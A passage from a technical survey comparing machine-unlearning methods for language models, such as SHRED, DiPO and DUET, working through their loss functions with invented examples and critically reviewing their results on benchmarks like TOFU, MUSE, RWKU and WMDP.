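Unilogit did better on RWKU, where Vasilev and colleagues used no retain data. The score for forgotten people fell from 68.4 to 20.4 and the score for neighbouring facts from 77.5 to 65.7. NPO lowered the score for forgotten people about as much, to 19.3, but lowered the score for neighbouring facts further, to 60.0. In a test on listings from an online marketplace, Unilogit almost completely removed one seller's 387 items, lowering the overlap with the original descriptions from 89.3 to 0.2. The overlap for other sellers' items fell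 only from 80.8 to 78.2. But in another run with different settings, the overlap for other sellers' items fell to 25.8, so Unilogit needs tuning even without γ.

### Low probability as a mark

UNDIAL and Unilogit lower the probability of "in" and "the" as readily as that of "Historical". Vasilev and colleagues list this among Unilogit's limitations. Dong and colleagues also tried a version of UNDIAL that trains only on nouns and names, which a grammar parser finds automatically. This version kept more of the model's language ability for the same amount of forgetting, but a verb or an adjective can also reveal a private fact.

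*SHRED* (Hu, Rostami and colleagues, 2026) uses the model's own token probabilities to choose which tokens to forget. Even a model that has memorised a passage usually assigns lower probability to its names and dates than to its grammatical words. SHRED runs the original model over the forget text and records the probability of each actual next token. It skips the opening tokens, or the question in a question-answer pair, because early tokens are hard to predict whatever they contain. It then selects the least probable fraction P of the remaining tokens, normally 50%.

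Suppose a model gives these probabilities to the words that follow "Carmen Montenegro" (the numbers are invented):

| predominantly | writes | in | the | genre | of | historical | fiction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.62 | 0.97 | 0.99 | 0.98 | 0.94 | 0.99 | 0.81 | 0.93 |

With P at 50%, SHRED selects "predominantly", "historical", "fiction" and "genre". The probabilities of "historical" and "fiction" are high in absolute terms, but low for this sentence. With P at 25%, SHRED would select only "predominantly" and "historical".

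At each selected position, SHRED sets the logit of the memorised token to minus infinity, which removes it from the target. A wider variant also removes the most likely tokens that together hold 90% of the probability, in case the model knows a paraphrase. If "Historical" had 0.80 and "Period" 0.15, it would remove both. At every other position, the target is the original model's unedited distribution. If $q_t$ is the target at position t and T is the set of positions after the opening, the loss is

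$$L_{SHRED}(\theta) = \sum_{x \in D_f} \sum_{t \in T} D_{KL}\big(q_t \,\|\, \pi_\theta(\cdot \mid x_{<t})\big)$$

The unedited positions serve as a retain set, so SHRED needs no other data. To save memory, Hu and colleagues keep only the K most likely tokens of each target. Their published formula also rescales the student's probabilities over those K tokens. Taken literally, this would leave the removed token out of the comparison, so the student would match the target, with zero loss, before any training. In practice, the student's probabilities presumably include the removed token, as in the version above.

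Hu and colleagues tested SHRED on TOFU, MUSE, RWKU and Hubble, a set of 8-billion-parameter models pre-trained from scratch for studying memorisation. Each cell below gives the score before unlearning, after SHRED and for the retrained model, which RWKU doesn't have:

| Benchmark | Forgotten content (lower is better) | Utility (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|
| MUSE, news | 0.584 / 0.202 / 0.208 | 0.552 / 0.389 / 0.550 |
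| MUSE, books | 0.594 / 0.237 / 0.289 | 0.669 / 0.519 / 0.745 |
| Hubble, entity facts | 1.000 / 0.113 / 0.119 | 0.501 / 0.512 / 0.515 |
| Hubble, literature | 0.197 / 0.176 / 0.169 | 0.501 / 0.505 / 0.515 |
| RWKU | 80.1 / 27.7 / – | 63.5 / 56.5 / – |

A model unlearned with SHRED forgets about as much as a retrained model on most of these tests. General knowledge, which is how Hubble measures utility, barely changed. MUSE instead measures knowledge of similar texts that the model should keep, and that score fell by 30% on news and 22% on books. The unedited words in a forgotten article help the model keep its grammar and general behaviour, but they can't preserve its knowledge of other articles.

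TOFU's combined utility score hides a similar loss. In a breakdown by type of question, the combined score rose from 0.63 before unlearning to 0.66 after SHRED, but the average probability of correct answers about the remaining invented authors fell from 0.99 to 0.74. The combined score rose because the probability of correct answers rose from 0.07 to 0.25 for real authors and from 0.02 to 0.11 for world facts. Hu and colleagues suggest that fine-tuning on invented authors had crowded out this real knowledge, and that unlearning let some of it return.

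Hu and colleagues also give the example of Rajeev Majumdar, an author the model was meant to forget, who was born on June 9, 1951. After SHRED, the model gave the birth date as March 25, 1951. They count this as forgotten, although the year is still correct. The matching year may be a coincidence, but the retrained model gave 1971.

Choosing only some positions seems to help. On TOFU, values of P between 50% and 75% gave the best balance between forgetting and utility. At 10% the model forgot little, and at 100%, where SHRED is essentially UNDIAL, it lost more utility for the same forgetting. Very small batches, even one example at a time, preserved utility better than large ones. Training small add-on matrices (LoRA) instead of the full model lowered utility by about 8 points. Once training had converged, tens of thousands of extra steps changed utility by at most 0.02.

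### When low probability misleads

Hu and colleagues support their selection rule with examples from six kinds of memorised text, but they do not compare its selections with human annotations. A word can be improbable for reasons unrelated to privacy. "Predominantly" has the lowest probability in the invented sentence because "mainly" or "usually" would fit just as well. P also fixes how many words SHRED selects, so SHRED treats half the positions in a passage as informative even if the passage contains only one private detail.

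A sensitive word can also be very easy to predict. A model trained on thousands of texts about Stephen King may give "Carrie" a higher probability than the words around it. SHRED could then leave "Carrie" among the unedited positions, where training preserves it. Hu and colleagues say their rule is meant for information with little support elsewhere in the training data, such as uncommon names. The famous people in RWKU don't fit that description well, and SHRED left a score of 27.7 on that benchmark. But nobody has shown that missed words were the reason.

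Low probability can also mean that the model never learned the fact. In that case, SHRED should do less harm to other answers than gradient ascent did in Kim and colleagues' experiment, because the push on a removed token equals its probability, which is small. The wider variant is riskier because it removes whatever the model gives the highest probability at that position.

Finally, the selection can only find words that are in the text. On the cybersecurity part of WMDP, SHRED lowered accuracy by only about 3 to 5 points without seriously damaging general knowledge. Hu and colleagues searched WMDP's forget documents for keywords from the correct answers and found them for 92.9% of the biology questions but only 46.1% of the cybersecurity questions. They read five of the cybersecurity matches, and only one document contained relevant knowledge, so they estimate that the documents cover 10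 to 15% of the cybersecurity questions. Five examples are too few to support such a precise figure, but a method that edits individual words is poorly suited to removing a whole field of knowledge.

### Blurring the model's attention

Another way to get a less certain teacher is to smooth the model's attention, which determines how much each earlier word influences the next prediction. In *Attention Smoothing Is All You Need for Unlearning*, Zare Zade, Zhou and colleagues (2026) divide the attention scores by a temperature τ above 1 before softmax, which spreads attention more evenly over the earlier words. On TOFU, this made factual words much less likely but had a smaller effect on grammatical ones. They then train the model with ordinary attention to match the smoothed one on the forget set, with a separate loss on retain data.

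When the model had to forget 20 TOFU authors, the average of its forgetting and utility scores was 76.3 out of 100, compared with 67.8 for the best competing method. The method needs no labels on individual words for training, but someone has to find a suitable temperature τ for each task, because too high a value turns the teacher's answers into gibberish.

### Measuring knowledge as energy

Yang, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Distinguishable Deletion*, avoid naming a token to lower at all. Like Zhai and colleagues, they object that lowering a named token can leave the model confident in another. They use one number for the whole set of logits, called the free energy:

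$$E = -T \log \sum_{v} e^{z_v / T}$$

T is a temperature, which Yang and colleagues set to 1. Large logits give low energy, which they take to mean that the model has a definite answer. They take high energy to mean that it is choosing words more or less at random. For example, the logits 4, 2, 1 and 1 give an energy of −4.21, and four logits of 0 give −1.39.

However, adding the same number to every logit lowers the energy by that number without changing any of the probabilities. Four logits of 5 have an energy of −6.39, lower than in the Montenegro example, even though they make all four tokens equally likely. The link between energy and knowledge therefore has to come from how trained models behave, not from the mathematics alone. Yang and colleagues found some evidence for it on TOFU, where methods that unlearned better tended to leave forgotten content with higher energy.

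Their loss pushes the energy of forget-set answers above a margin $m_f$ and keeps the energy of retain-set answers below a margin $m_r$:

$$L_{energy} = \mathbb{E}_{D_f} \sum_i \max(m_f - E_i,\, 0)^2 + \mathbb{E}_{D_r} \sum_j \max(E_j - m_r,\, 0)^2$$

Each margin comes from the original model's logits at that position, $m_f$ from the bottom half and $m_r$ from the top half. In the Montenegro example, the bottom half (1 and 1) has an energy of −1.69, so training would have to raise the energy from −4.21 to at least −1.69. The forget-set answer is still needed, but only as context to bring the model to the positions where the loss measures energy. Yang and colleagues add ordinary training on the retain set because the energy loss alone doesn't protect it well enough.

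When the trained model answers a question, a filter averages the five highest energies in the response. If the result is above a threshold halfway between the average margins, the user gets a refusal from a set of templates instead.

In a test on 20 TOFU authors with the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1, the method scored 9.55 out of 10 for erasing. Retention was 7.43, almost the same as the 7.46 before unlearning. Language quality was 8.68, compared with 7.28 for DPO. That comparison favours methods that refuse, because GPT-4o graded the replies under instructions to give at most 3 out of 10 for relevance if the model didn't refuse, so a retrained model that made a plausible guess would score badly.

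The filter doesn't account for all of the forgetting, though. In a smaller Llama model, the probability of the forgotten answers fell to 0.003, so training changed the predictions as well as the energy. On MUSE's news articles, the score for forgotten knowledge fell to 0.75, far below the 33.9 of the retrained model in Vasilev and colleagues' experiments, and utility dropped from 54.3 to 39.1.

### What the methods still need

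| Method | Marks on sensitive words | Replacement response | Text to forget | Retain data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Generic predictions | from GPT-4 | from GPT-4 and the model | yes | no |
| UNDIAL | no | no | yes | no |
| Unilogit | no | no | yes | usually |
| SHRED | no | no | yes | no |
| Attention smoothing | no | no | yes | yes |
| Energy | no | templates for refusals | yes | yes |

A company that isn't allowed to keep someone's address therefore can't use any of these methods on the address itself. The methods also don't solve the problem of incomplete requests, because the probabilities can show which words in a text are informative, but not which facts someone left out of it.

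## How can a model learn from a preferred and a rejected distribution?

Self-distillation gives a model one edited distribution to copy. *Distribution Preference Optimization* (Qin, Wu and colleagues, 2025) uses two, a preferred distribution for the model to move towards and a rejected one for it to move away from. The method, DiPO, compares them much as DPO compares a good answer with a bad one. Both distributions come from the model's own logits, so nobody has to write a replacement response.

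### Why NPO lacks a positive signal

NPO lowers the probability of the undesirable response, but its loss doesn't favour any other answer to the same question. *Alternate Preference Optimization for Unlearning Factual Knowledge in Large Language Models* (Mekala, Dorna and colleagues, 2024) tested the effect on 20 TOFU authors, using GPT-4o mini to judge whether the model's replies about them were sensible and consistent with the question. NPO scored 0.20 out of 1, although its forget quality was 0.68, far above the usual threshold of 0.05. Forget quality can't detect nonsense because it is calculated from the probabilities of prewritten answers, not from what the model writes.

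Refusal training gives the model a positive signal, but the model also starts refusing other questions. Qin and colleagues argue that producing better replacement answers requires domain knowledge or carefully designed prompts, because there are so many possible answers. A next-token distribution, by contrast, already covers every alternative token because the vocabulary is finite.

This argument is weaker for short questions and answers. Mekala and colleagues prompted the model to rewrite each forget-set answer with different facts, then trained on the rewritten answers with a version of DPO. Their method, AltPO, scored 0.86 for sensible replies and 0.74 for forget quality. The method still needs the undesirable response, both in the prompt and as the rejected answer.

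Replacements are probably harder to write for computer code, which has to run. *Large Language Model Unlearning for Source Code* (Jiang, Dong and colleagues, 2025) tested four existing methods for making a model forget copyrighted code, two of which train it towards template replies. Forget quality reached about 90% on the paper's own scale, but the model's coding ability fell by more than 60%. Some models refused to write code, while others repeated line breaks or produced invalid syntax. The paper's own method, PROD, also takes its positive signal from a distribution, which it creates by removing the unwanted token's probability from the original model's predictions and preserving the pattern of the rest.

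### Deriving the loss

DiPO builds on a derivation in *Token-level Direct Preference Optimization* (2024). Zeng, Liu and colleagues wanted to control how far a model drifts at each token during ordinary preference training. They treat writing as a series of decisions in which the model sees the query and the tokens so far, then chooses the next token z. Q(z) is the total reward the model can expect after choosing z.

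Suppose that training maximises reward, with a penalty of strength β for departing from the frozen original model $\pi_{ref}$. The best possible next-token distribution is then

$$\pi^*(z) = \frac{\pi_{ref}(z)\, e^{Q(z)/\beta}}{Z}$$

where Z makes the probabilities add up to 1. Taking logarithms gives Q(z) in terms of the two distributions. Subtracting the average of Q under the original model then gives the reward for choosing z over a typical token:

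$$r(z) = \beta \log \frac{\pi^*(z)}{\pi_{ref}(z)} + \beta D_{KL}(\pi_{ref} \,\|\, \pi^*)$$

Z cancels out. A token gets a higher reward if the best distribution gives it a higher probability than the original model does. The KL term is the same for every token.

Qin and colleagues extend this from tokens to distributions. The reward of a distribution π is the average reward of the tokens drawn from it:

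$$r_\pi = \sum_z \pi(z)\, r(z) = \beta\left[D_{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{ref}) - D_{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi^*) + D_{KL}(\pi_{ref} \,\|\, \pi^*)\right]$$

The reward is therefore high when a distribution is far from the original model and close to the best one. The total $R_\pi$ is the sum of these rewards over every position of a response y.

The next step uses the Bradley-Terry model, a standard formula for choices between two options, which DPO also uses. It sets the probability of preferring $\pi_w$ to $\pi_l$ at $\sigma(R_{\pi_w} - R_{\pi_l})$. The last KL term appears in both rewards and cancels. Qin and colleagues then put the model in training, $\pi_\theta$, in the place of the unknown $\pi^*$, and take the negative logarithm. If D stands for the KL divergence added up over all positions, the loss for one response is

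$$L_{DiPO} = -\log \sigma(\beta M)$$

$$M = D(\pi_l \,\|\, \pi_\theta) - D(\pi_w \,\|\, \pi_\theta) + D(\pi_w \,\|\, \pi_{ref}) - D(\pi_l \,\|\, \pi_{ref})$$

At the start, $\pi_\theta$ equals $\pi_{ref}$ and M is zero. The loss falls as the model's distance from the rejected distribution grows relative to its distance from the preferred one. Writing out the divergences makes M simpler:

$$M = \sum_t \sum_z \left(\pi_w(z) - \pi_l(z)\right) \log \frac{\pi_\theta(z)}{\pi_{ref}(z)}$$

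For a fixed pair, a step of gradient descent therefore pushes the logit of token z by an amount proportional to

$$\beta\,(1 - \sigma(\beta M))\,(\pi_w(z) - \pi_l(z))$$

Tokens that are more likely in the preferred distribution gain, and tokens that are more likely in the rejected one lose.

Qin and colleagues conclude from their gradient analysis that the model moves closer to $\pi_w$ and further from $\pi_l$. But lowering the loss only requires the difference between these two distances to grow, so a model that has moved past $\pi_w$ can keep lowering the loss while getting further from both.

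The derivation also does not specify which distribution should be preferred. In DPO, people or templates supply that information, while in DiPO it depends entirely on how the pair is built.

### Building the pair

DiPO takes the logits of the most likely tokens at a position and sets all the others to zero. Qin and colleagues call the result the memory vector, m. Subtracting a scaled copy of it from the logits gives a distribution that promotes forgetting, and adding it gives one that strengthens the memory:

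$$\pi_f = \mathrm{softmax}(z - \alpha m), \qquad \pi_m = \mathrm{softmax}(z + \alpha m)$$

Here z is the whole set of logits and α is the scale. On the forget set, $\pi_f$ is the preferred distribution and $\pi_m$ is the rejected one. On the retain set, the two are reversed. The total loss is the sum of the forget and retain losses, weighted equally.

Suppose that the logits for Montenegro's genre are 4, 2, 1 and 0, that m contains only the top token, and that α is 0.5. The logit of "Historical" becomes 4 − 2 = 2 in the preferred distribution and 4 + 2 = 6 in the rejected one:

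| Next token | Original | Preferred | Rejected | Preferred minus rejected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Historical | 0.83 | 0.40 | 0.97 | −0.57 |
| Romance | 0.11 | 0.40 | 0.02 | +0.38 |
| Mystery | 0.04 | 0.15 | 0.01 | +0.14 |
| Fantasy | 0.02 | 0.05 | 0.00 | +0.05 |

The last column gives the direction of the push on each logit. If the pair stayed fixed, the push would continue even after the model reached the preferred distribution. At that point, the logit of "Historical" would have fallen by 2 relative to the others, which adds 2 × 0.57 ≈ 1.15 to M. In an answer with 20 such positions, M would be about 23. With β at 0.05, the value in the TOFU experiments, the factor 1 − σ(βM) would have dropped from 0.50 to 0.24, so the push would still have almost half its original strength. In UNDIAL, the push is zero once the model matches its target.

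According to the pseudocode, DiPO rebuilds both the preferred and the rejected distribution from the current model at every step. If "Period" replaces "Historical" as the most likely word, the next pair lowers the probability of "Period" as well. UNDIAL and PROD compute their targets once from the original model, so those targets can't adapt in this way.

The real memory vector also contains many more tokens than the one in the example. DiPO includes the top 5% of the vocabulary (1,600 of Llama 2's 32,000 tokens) and any other token with at least 5% of the top token's probability. With α at 0.5, subtracting the vector halves every selected logit, which mostly flattens the distribution. If m contained both "Historical" and "Romance" in the example, the pushes would be −0.41, +0.15, +0.19 and +0.07. "Romance" would then gain less than "Mystery", although it started out more likely.

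This matters if the second most likely word is a paraphrase of the fact. *LLM Unlearning with LLM Beliefs* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2025) gives an example from TOFU, a question about which language the invented author Hsiao Yun-Hwa writes in. NPO lowered the probability of the original answer from 0.98 to 0.06, but the model still replied, "She mainly writes in English." Li, Wang and colleagues also sampled other answers from the original model and found that the most probable ones were closest in meaning to the undesirable response. NPO made these answers more likely at first, and much of their probability remained throughout training.

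BS-T, a method for individual tokens, applies gradient ascent to a mixture of the written token and the model's current top tokens. Like DiPO, it acts on several likely tokens at once, but it always includes the written token and has no preferred distribution. On WMDP, BS-T lowered accuracy on the biology questions to 26% and kept MMLU accuracy at 52%, compared with 27% and 44% for NPO. But on 20 TOFU authors with an 8-billion-parameter model, both methods had the same combined score for forgetting and utility, 0.63. Acting on more than the written token seems useful, but the benefit varies between benchmarks.

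### A constant that changes the pair

Like the free energy, DiPO's memory vector changes if someone adds the same number to every logit, and so does the pair, although the model's own probabilities stay the same. Here is the probability of "Historical" in the same example after such a shift:

| Added to every logit | Top logit | Original | Preferred | Rejected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| +5 | 9 | 0.83 | 0.05 | 0.998 |
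| 0 | 4 | 0.83 | 0.40 | 0.97 |
| −4 | 0 | 0.83 | 0.83 | 0.83 |
| −5 | −1 | 0.83 | 0.89 | 0.75 |

When the top logit is zero, the two distributions are identical and the model has nothing to learn from them. When the top logit is negative, subtracting half of its value raises it, so the preferred distribution makes "Historical" more likely. Training on the forget set would then strengthen the memory.

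DiPO's results with Llama 2 suggest that the model's top logits are usually positive, but the same α could still have very different effects in two models that make identical predictions. UNDIAL avoids this problem by subtracting a fixed number from the logit. DiPO could avoid it by measuring each selected logit from the lowest selected one before scaling. Replacing the logits with log-probabilities would not be safe, because log-probabilities are never positive and would swap the preferred and rejected distributions.

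### Results on TOFU

Qin and colleagues trained Llama 2 with 7 billion parameters to forget 20 TOFU authors. They report the average of five runs, both at the epoch (pass through the data) with the highest forget quality and at the end of training:

| Method | Forget quality, best epoch | Utility, best epoch | Forget quality, final epoch | Utility, final epoch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DiPO | 0.86 | 0.57 | 0.84 | 0.56 |
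| NPO with retain loss | 0.45 | 0.55 | 0.17 | 0.53 |
| NPO alone | 0.10 | 0.07 | 0.0005 | 0 |
| Retrained model | 1.00 | 0.62 | 1.00 | 0.62 |

DiPO's stability is probably more useful than the higher peak. Finding the best epoch requires a retrained model for comparison, and a developer who had one wouldn't need unlearning. DiPO loses almost nothing if training runs to the end.

The scores of 0.45 and 0.86 are both p-values well above 0.05, and the difference between them doesn't mean that DiPO made the model forget twice as much. With 400 questions, a p-value of 0.45 corresponds to a largest gap of about 6 percentage points between the two cumulative distributions of truth ratios, 0.86 to about 4 points, and the threshold of 0.05 to nearly 10.

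The scores of the competing methods also depend on who runs them. Using Llama 2, Mekala and colleagues got 0.68 for NPO and 0.74 for AltPO, while Qin and colleagues got 0.45 and 0.58 with the same model. Qin and colleagues also report DiPO's 0.86 as the average of five runs in one comparison and as the best of five in another, which makes it hard to judge how much the runs varied.

Their sample answers are less convincing than the scores. When asked about Hsiao Yun-Hwa's language, the DiPO model replied that her newest works are typically in Chinese, "unlike her earlier works written in English". Qin and colleagues count this as successful forgetting, but they count an NPO answer that also mentions English as a failure. Their claim fits better with the answers about which award an author called Rohani had won. The DiPO model named an invented German literary prize, while the NPO model repeated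 "nor" and "hopefully".

### The role of the retain loss

DiPO's results depend heavily on what it does with the retain set. Qin and colleagues combined different losses on the same 20 authors:

| Forget loss | Retain loss | Forget quality | Utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| DiPO | DiPO | 0.84 | 0.56 |
| DiPO | ordinary training | 0.00003 | 0.65 |
| NPO | DiPO | 0.03 | 0.004 |
| DiPO | none | 0.51 | 0.18 |

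With ordinary training on the retain set, forget quality drops to 3 × 10⁻⁵, which corresponds to a gap of about 17 percentage points between the cumulative distributions, compared with about 33 before unlearning. Utility rises to 0.65, slightly above the original model's 0.62.

Qin and colleagues see this as evidence that the two halves of DiPO should be used together. A simpler explanation is that ordinary training overpowers the forget loss. DiPO multiplies the forget loss's gradient by β(1 − σ(βM)), which starts at only 0.025, while ordinary training has no such factor. Qin and colleagues gave both losses equal weight, so the experiment can't show whether giving ordinary training a lower weight would have worked.

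The ordinary retain loss raises the probability of the written answer, while DiPO's retain loss uses that answer only as context and strengthens the tokens to which the model currently assigns high probability. If unlearning has already replaced a correct answer with a wrong one, DiPO's loss can reinforce the mistake, which may be one reason utility is lower with it.

Without any retain loss, DiPO keeps more utility than gradient ascent or NPO, but its utility still falls severely, to 0.18. That run also used a different learning rate and a higher β, so it isn't a clean comparison with the others. None of the experiments removes the rejected distribution while keeping the preferred one, so it is unclear how much DiPO gains from using the pair rather than training towards $\pi_f$ alone.

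### Results on news articles

DiPO does less well on MUSE's news articles:

| Measure | Before | NPO with retain loss | DiPO | Retrained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wording of forgotten articles | 58.3 | 1.2 | 31.7 | 20.8 |
| Knowledge from forgotten articles | 62.9 | 54.6 | 53.2 | 33.1 |
| Privacy leakage (ideal: 0) | −99.8 | 105.8 | 98.1 | 0 |
| Knowledge from retained articles | 54.3 | 40.5 | 51.5 | 53.8 |

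DiPO preserves the retained knowledge well. Qin and colleagues also found that it kept more utility than the other methods when they enlarged the forget set or made several deletion requests in a row. But the model's score on the knowledge it was meant to forget falls only from 62.9 to 53.2, about a third of the way to the retrained model's score. The model has lost much of the articles' exact wording but can still answer many questions about their content.

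The privacy score has gone from the negative extreme almost to the positive one. Hu and colleagues explain that a negative score means the forgotten text still looks like training data, while a positive score means it looks less like training data than text the model has never seen. DiPO's score may be positive because the method lowers the probability of the likely words at every position in the forgotten articles, which makes the whole text unusually improbable. Qin and colleagues accept that their simple way of building the pair of distributions may not prevent this kind of leak.

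In Hu and colleagues' experiments on the same benchmark, SHRED, which removes memorised tokens only at selected positions, had a privacy score of −12.2. It preserved less knowledge of the retained articles than DiPO did, but it used no retain set to protect that knowledge.

### Likely tokens and unlikely positions

DiPO and SHRED can act on the same word, even though DiPO targets high probabilities and SHRED targets low ones. This is because DiPO compares the possible tokens at one position, while SHRED compares the tokens that appear in the text across positions. In the sentence about Montenegro's genre, "historical" is the most likely word at its position, so DiPO lowers its probability. It is also less predictable than most other words in the sentence, so SHRED selects its position.

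The methods differ most on grammatical words. SHRED leaves the "in" after "writes" unchanged because the model predicts it with near certainty, while DiPO lowers its probability. If the logits there were 8, 2, 1 and 0, with α at 0.5 and only the top token in m, the probability of "in" would be 0.996 originally and 0.83 in the preferred distribution. The push would be 0.17, compared with 0.57 for "Historical". DiPO would therefore push the more predictable word less, but a thoroughly memorised fact can be just as predictable as a preposition.

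Qin and colleagues argue that suppressing harmless words is safe, because the vocabulary is so large that the alternatives are unlikely to be sensitive. This argument addresses the risk of leaks but not the risk of damaging the model's language. *What Should LLMs Forget* found that words carrying the relevant knowledge make up less than 10% of replies on RWKU and less than 17% on MUSE, so most of the positions DiPO trains on contain nothing that needs to be forgotten. DiPO relies on the retain loss to limit the damage.

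DiPO acts at every token position, which helps when low probability is a poor guide to which tokens are informative. *Forget What Matters, Keep the Rest* (2026) concludes that the probability of the written token captures only part of how informative it is. DiPO would still lower the probability of a famous title such as "Carrie", which SHRED may miss.

Training can also concentrate on the important words without selecting them beforehand. *What Should LLMs Forget* found that after training with RULE, an unlearning method based on reinforcement learning, the KL divergence from the original model was 0.770 at positions with relevant knowledge and 0.246 elsewhere. Most of the change was in the first token of each name or fact. Nobody has reported the same measurement for DiPO.

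If the model never learned Montenegro's genre, its most likely word might be "Romance". DiPO would lower that word's probability even though it is only a guess, because its loss does not take into account which word the response contains.

DiPO therefore needs the forget-set response, but not a replacement response or marks on sensitive words. The loss adds up divergences at each position of that response, and the model's prediction at each position depends on the words before it. For "Historical" to become likely, the model needs the text that leads up to it. That text could in principle come from the model itself, but Qin and colleagues used TOFU's written answers and MUSE's original articles.

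## Can an instruction replace a labelled answer?

Unlike DiPO, an instruction doesn't require the text of the answer. A chat model told to act as if it had never heard of Harry Potter will mostly comply. In *Guardrail Baselines for Unlearning in LLMs*, Thaker, Maurya and colleagues (2024) found that simple prompts and filters can achieve unlearning results comparable to fine-tuning.

The instruction doesn't change the model, though, so the knowledge comes back as soon as someone removes or overrides the instruction. Newer methods therefore use the instructed model as a teacher. A second copy, the student, gets the same questions without the instruction and learns to respond as the teacher does. This training requires only questions and a description of the subject.

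### Training an instruction into a model

The technique is older than its use in unlearning. *A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment* (2021) calls it context distillation and distinguishes it from training on the text of a prompt. A model that has just read the numbers from 1 to 63 predicts 64 next, whereas training on that list would make the model more likely to write similar lists. Training on the sentence "You have never heard of Harry Potter" would teach a model to write that sentence, while context distillation teaches it to behave as if it had never heard of Harry Potter. *Learning by Distilling Context* (2022) adds that developers can repeat the process with new instructions that overwrite old ones.

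If c is the instruction, x a question, $\pi_{ref}$ the frozen original model and $\pi_\theta$ the student, training looks for

$$\min_\theta \; \mathbb{E}_{x}\left[\mathrm{Diff}\big(\pi_\theta(\cdot \mid x),\; \pi_{ref}(\cdot \mid c, x)\big)\right]$$

where Diff is any measure of the distance between two distributions, such as the KL divergence. The undesirable response, y in the earlier formulas, doesn't appear. Suppose that someone asks which genre Carmen Montenegro writes in, and that the model gives these probabilities to the first token of its answer (the numbers are invented):

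| First token | Without the instruction | With the instruction |
|---|---|---|
| Carmen | 0.90 | 0.04 |
| She | 0.08 | 0.01 |
| I | 0.01 | 0.75 |
| Sorry | 0.01 | 0.20 |

The student learns to match the right-hand column. None of these words is secret, but an answer that starts with "I" will probably continue with "do not know".

### DUET

Zhong and colleagues train DUET on the first token alone. For the Harry Potter books, the instruction tells the teacher to unlearn the series and answer "as if you never knew about it". DUET computes the teacher's logits for the first token of each answer and picks the 1,000 highest. It then computes the student's logits for the same 1,000 tokens and adds up the differences using the Huber loss. In its common form, the loss for a difference d in one logit is

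$$\ell(d) = \begin{cases} \tfrac{1}{2}d^2 & \text{if } |d| \le 1 \\ |d| - \tfrac{1}{2} & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

If the student's logit for "Carmen" is 8 higher than the teacher's, the loss is 7.5, whereas half the squared difference would be 32. The gradient on that logit is 1 instead of 8, so a few extreme logits can't dominate training.

Zhong and colleagues match logits rather than probabilities because probabilities show only how confident the teacher is in one token relative to another. They match only the teacher's top 1,000 tokens because the rest of the vocabulary rarely affects the output and adds noise. But if the student's highest-scoring token isn't among those 1,000, the loss doesn't directly constrain it. A follow-up by Zhong, Liu and Zhu (2026), *Harmonizing Multi-Objective LLM Unlearning via Unified Domain Representation and Bidirectional Logit Distillation*, closes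 this gap by also comparing the logits of the student's top tokens.

The same loss covers the retain set. The teacher gets the Harry Potter instruction before retain questions too, but a model told to forget Harry Potter still answers a question about photosynthesis normally, so training the student to copy it preserves that knowledge. The developer therefore doesn't have to balance a forget loss against a retain loss.

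### Results on Harry Potter and hazardous knowledge

Zhong and colleagues trained Llama 3.2 with 3 billion parameters on 100 questions about the books and 100 retain questions. The Harry Potter questions came to 1,319 tokens and the retain questions to 914, while the books themselves have about 1.44 million. They then tested the model on 500 questions about the books. The first two scores below measure how much the model's answers overlap with the correct ones:

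| Method | Harry Potter (lower is better) | Retained knowledge | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before unlearning | 39.99 | 84.29 | 61.46 |
| Teacher, with the instruction | 4.52 | 80.09 | 61.46 |
| DUET | 5.98 | 78.33 | 61.45 |
| DUET without retain questions | 4.52 | 69.31 | 55.17 |
| FLAT | 0.64 | 58.33 | 58.92 |
| NPO | 26.83 | 69.69 | 54.79 |
| UNDIAL | 29.09 | 73.92 | 58.08 |
| Refusal training | 37.75 | 75.32 | 60.48 |

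DUET comes close to its teacher on all three scores, which is about as much as one can expect from distillation. The effect also spread well beyond the training questions. Training on 100 questions was enough to suppress the answers to 500, and training on 500 made little further difference.

The comparison with refusal training is less convincing. In Zhang and colleagues' experiments, refusal training made models refuse even common-sense questions, but in the DUET experiments it barely changed the answers, so the training may have been too light. Zhong and colleagues attribute DUET's advantage to the richer information in a whole distribution. But in one of their experiments, matching only the teacher's highest logit instead of 1,000 logits lowered the Harry Potter score from 6.12 to 5.66, a slight improvement, and lowered the retained-knowledge score from 76.33 to 63.23. The additional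 logits therefore seem to protect other knowledge more than they help the model forget.

DUET also needs careful tuning. With a third of the usual learning rate, the Harry Potter score was still 24.76. With a little more than twice the usual rate, it fell to 2.76, but the score for retained knowledge also fell, to 52.83. DUET was less effective on other models, where the score fell from 50.40 to 24.58 for Mistral 7B and from 31.89 to 16.72 for Qwen2.5 3B.

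On WMDP, Zhong and colleagues used 200 questions for each subject. Accuracy fell from 63.7% to 29.4% on biology and from 43.7% to 26.6% on cybersecurity, while MMLU accuracy rose slightly. When RMU also had retain data, it did almost as well, with 31.9% and 26.9%, but it trains on the hazardous text.

For the cybersecurity result, the teacher's instruction was to refuse all questions about computer security, including harmless ones, using a specified sentence. DUET therefore did use a written replacement response here, though only one for all 200 questions. A model that refuses everything about computer security has also lost useful knowledge, but this would barely lower its MMLU score, which is an average over 57 subjects.

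DUET's questions still came from the original texts, although a fan could have written the ones about Harry Potter from memory. Questions about a private person are more sensitive because they can themselves contain private facts, such as a date of birth.

### How much the wording matters

Zhong and colleagues repeated the Harry Potter test with different instructions for the teacher:

| Instruction | Harry Potter | Retained knowledge |
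|---|---|---|
| Before unlearning | 39.99 | 84.29 |
| Act as if you never knew the series | 5.98 | 78.33 |
| Don't answer questions about Harry Potter | 10.14 | 81.98 |
| Do not answer any question | 25.59 | 50.54 |
| Shorten your answer | 27.58 | 83.50 |

Claude Sonnet 4 refined the best instruction over several rounds, checking each version against test questions. An instruction that simply bans the subject works nearly as well, so naming the right subject matters more than the exact wording.

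The instruction "Shorten your answer" accounts for more than a third of DUET's improvement, even though it doesn't mention Harry Potter. This is probably because the score measures overlap in wording, and a shorter answer overlaps less with the reference answer even if it is correct. A score of around 27, which is about what NPO and UNDIAL got, therefore doesn't show that a model has forgotten anything. A change of style doesn't easily explain DUET's much lower score of 5.98.

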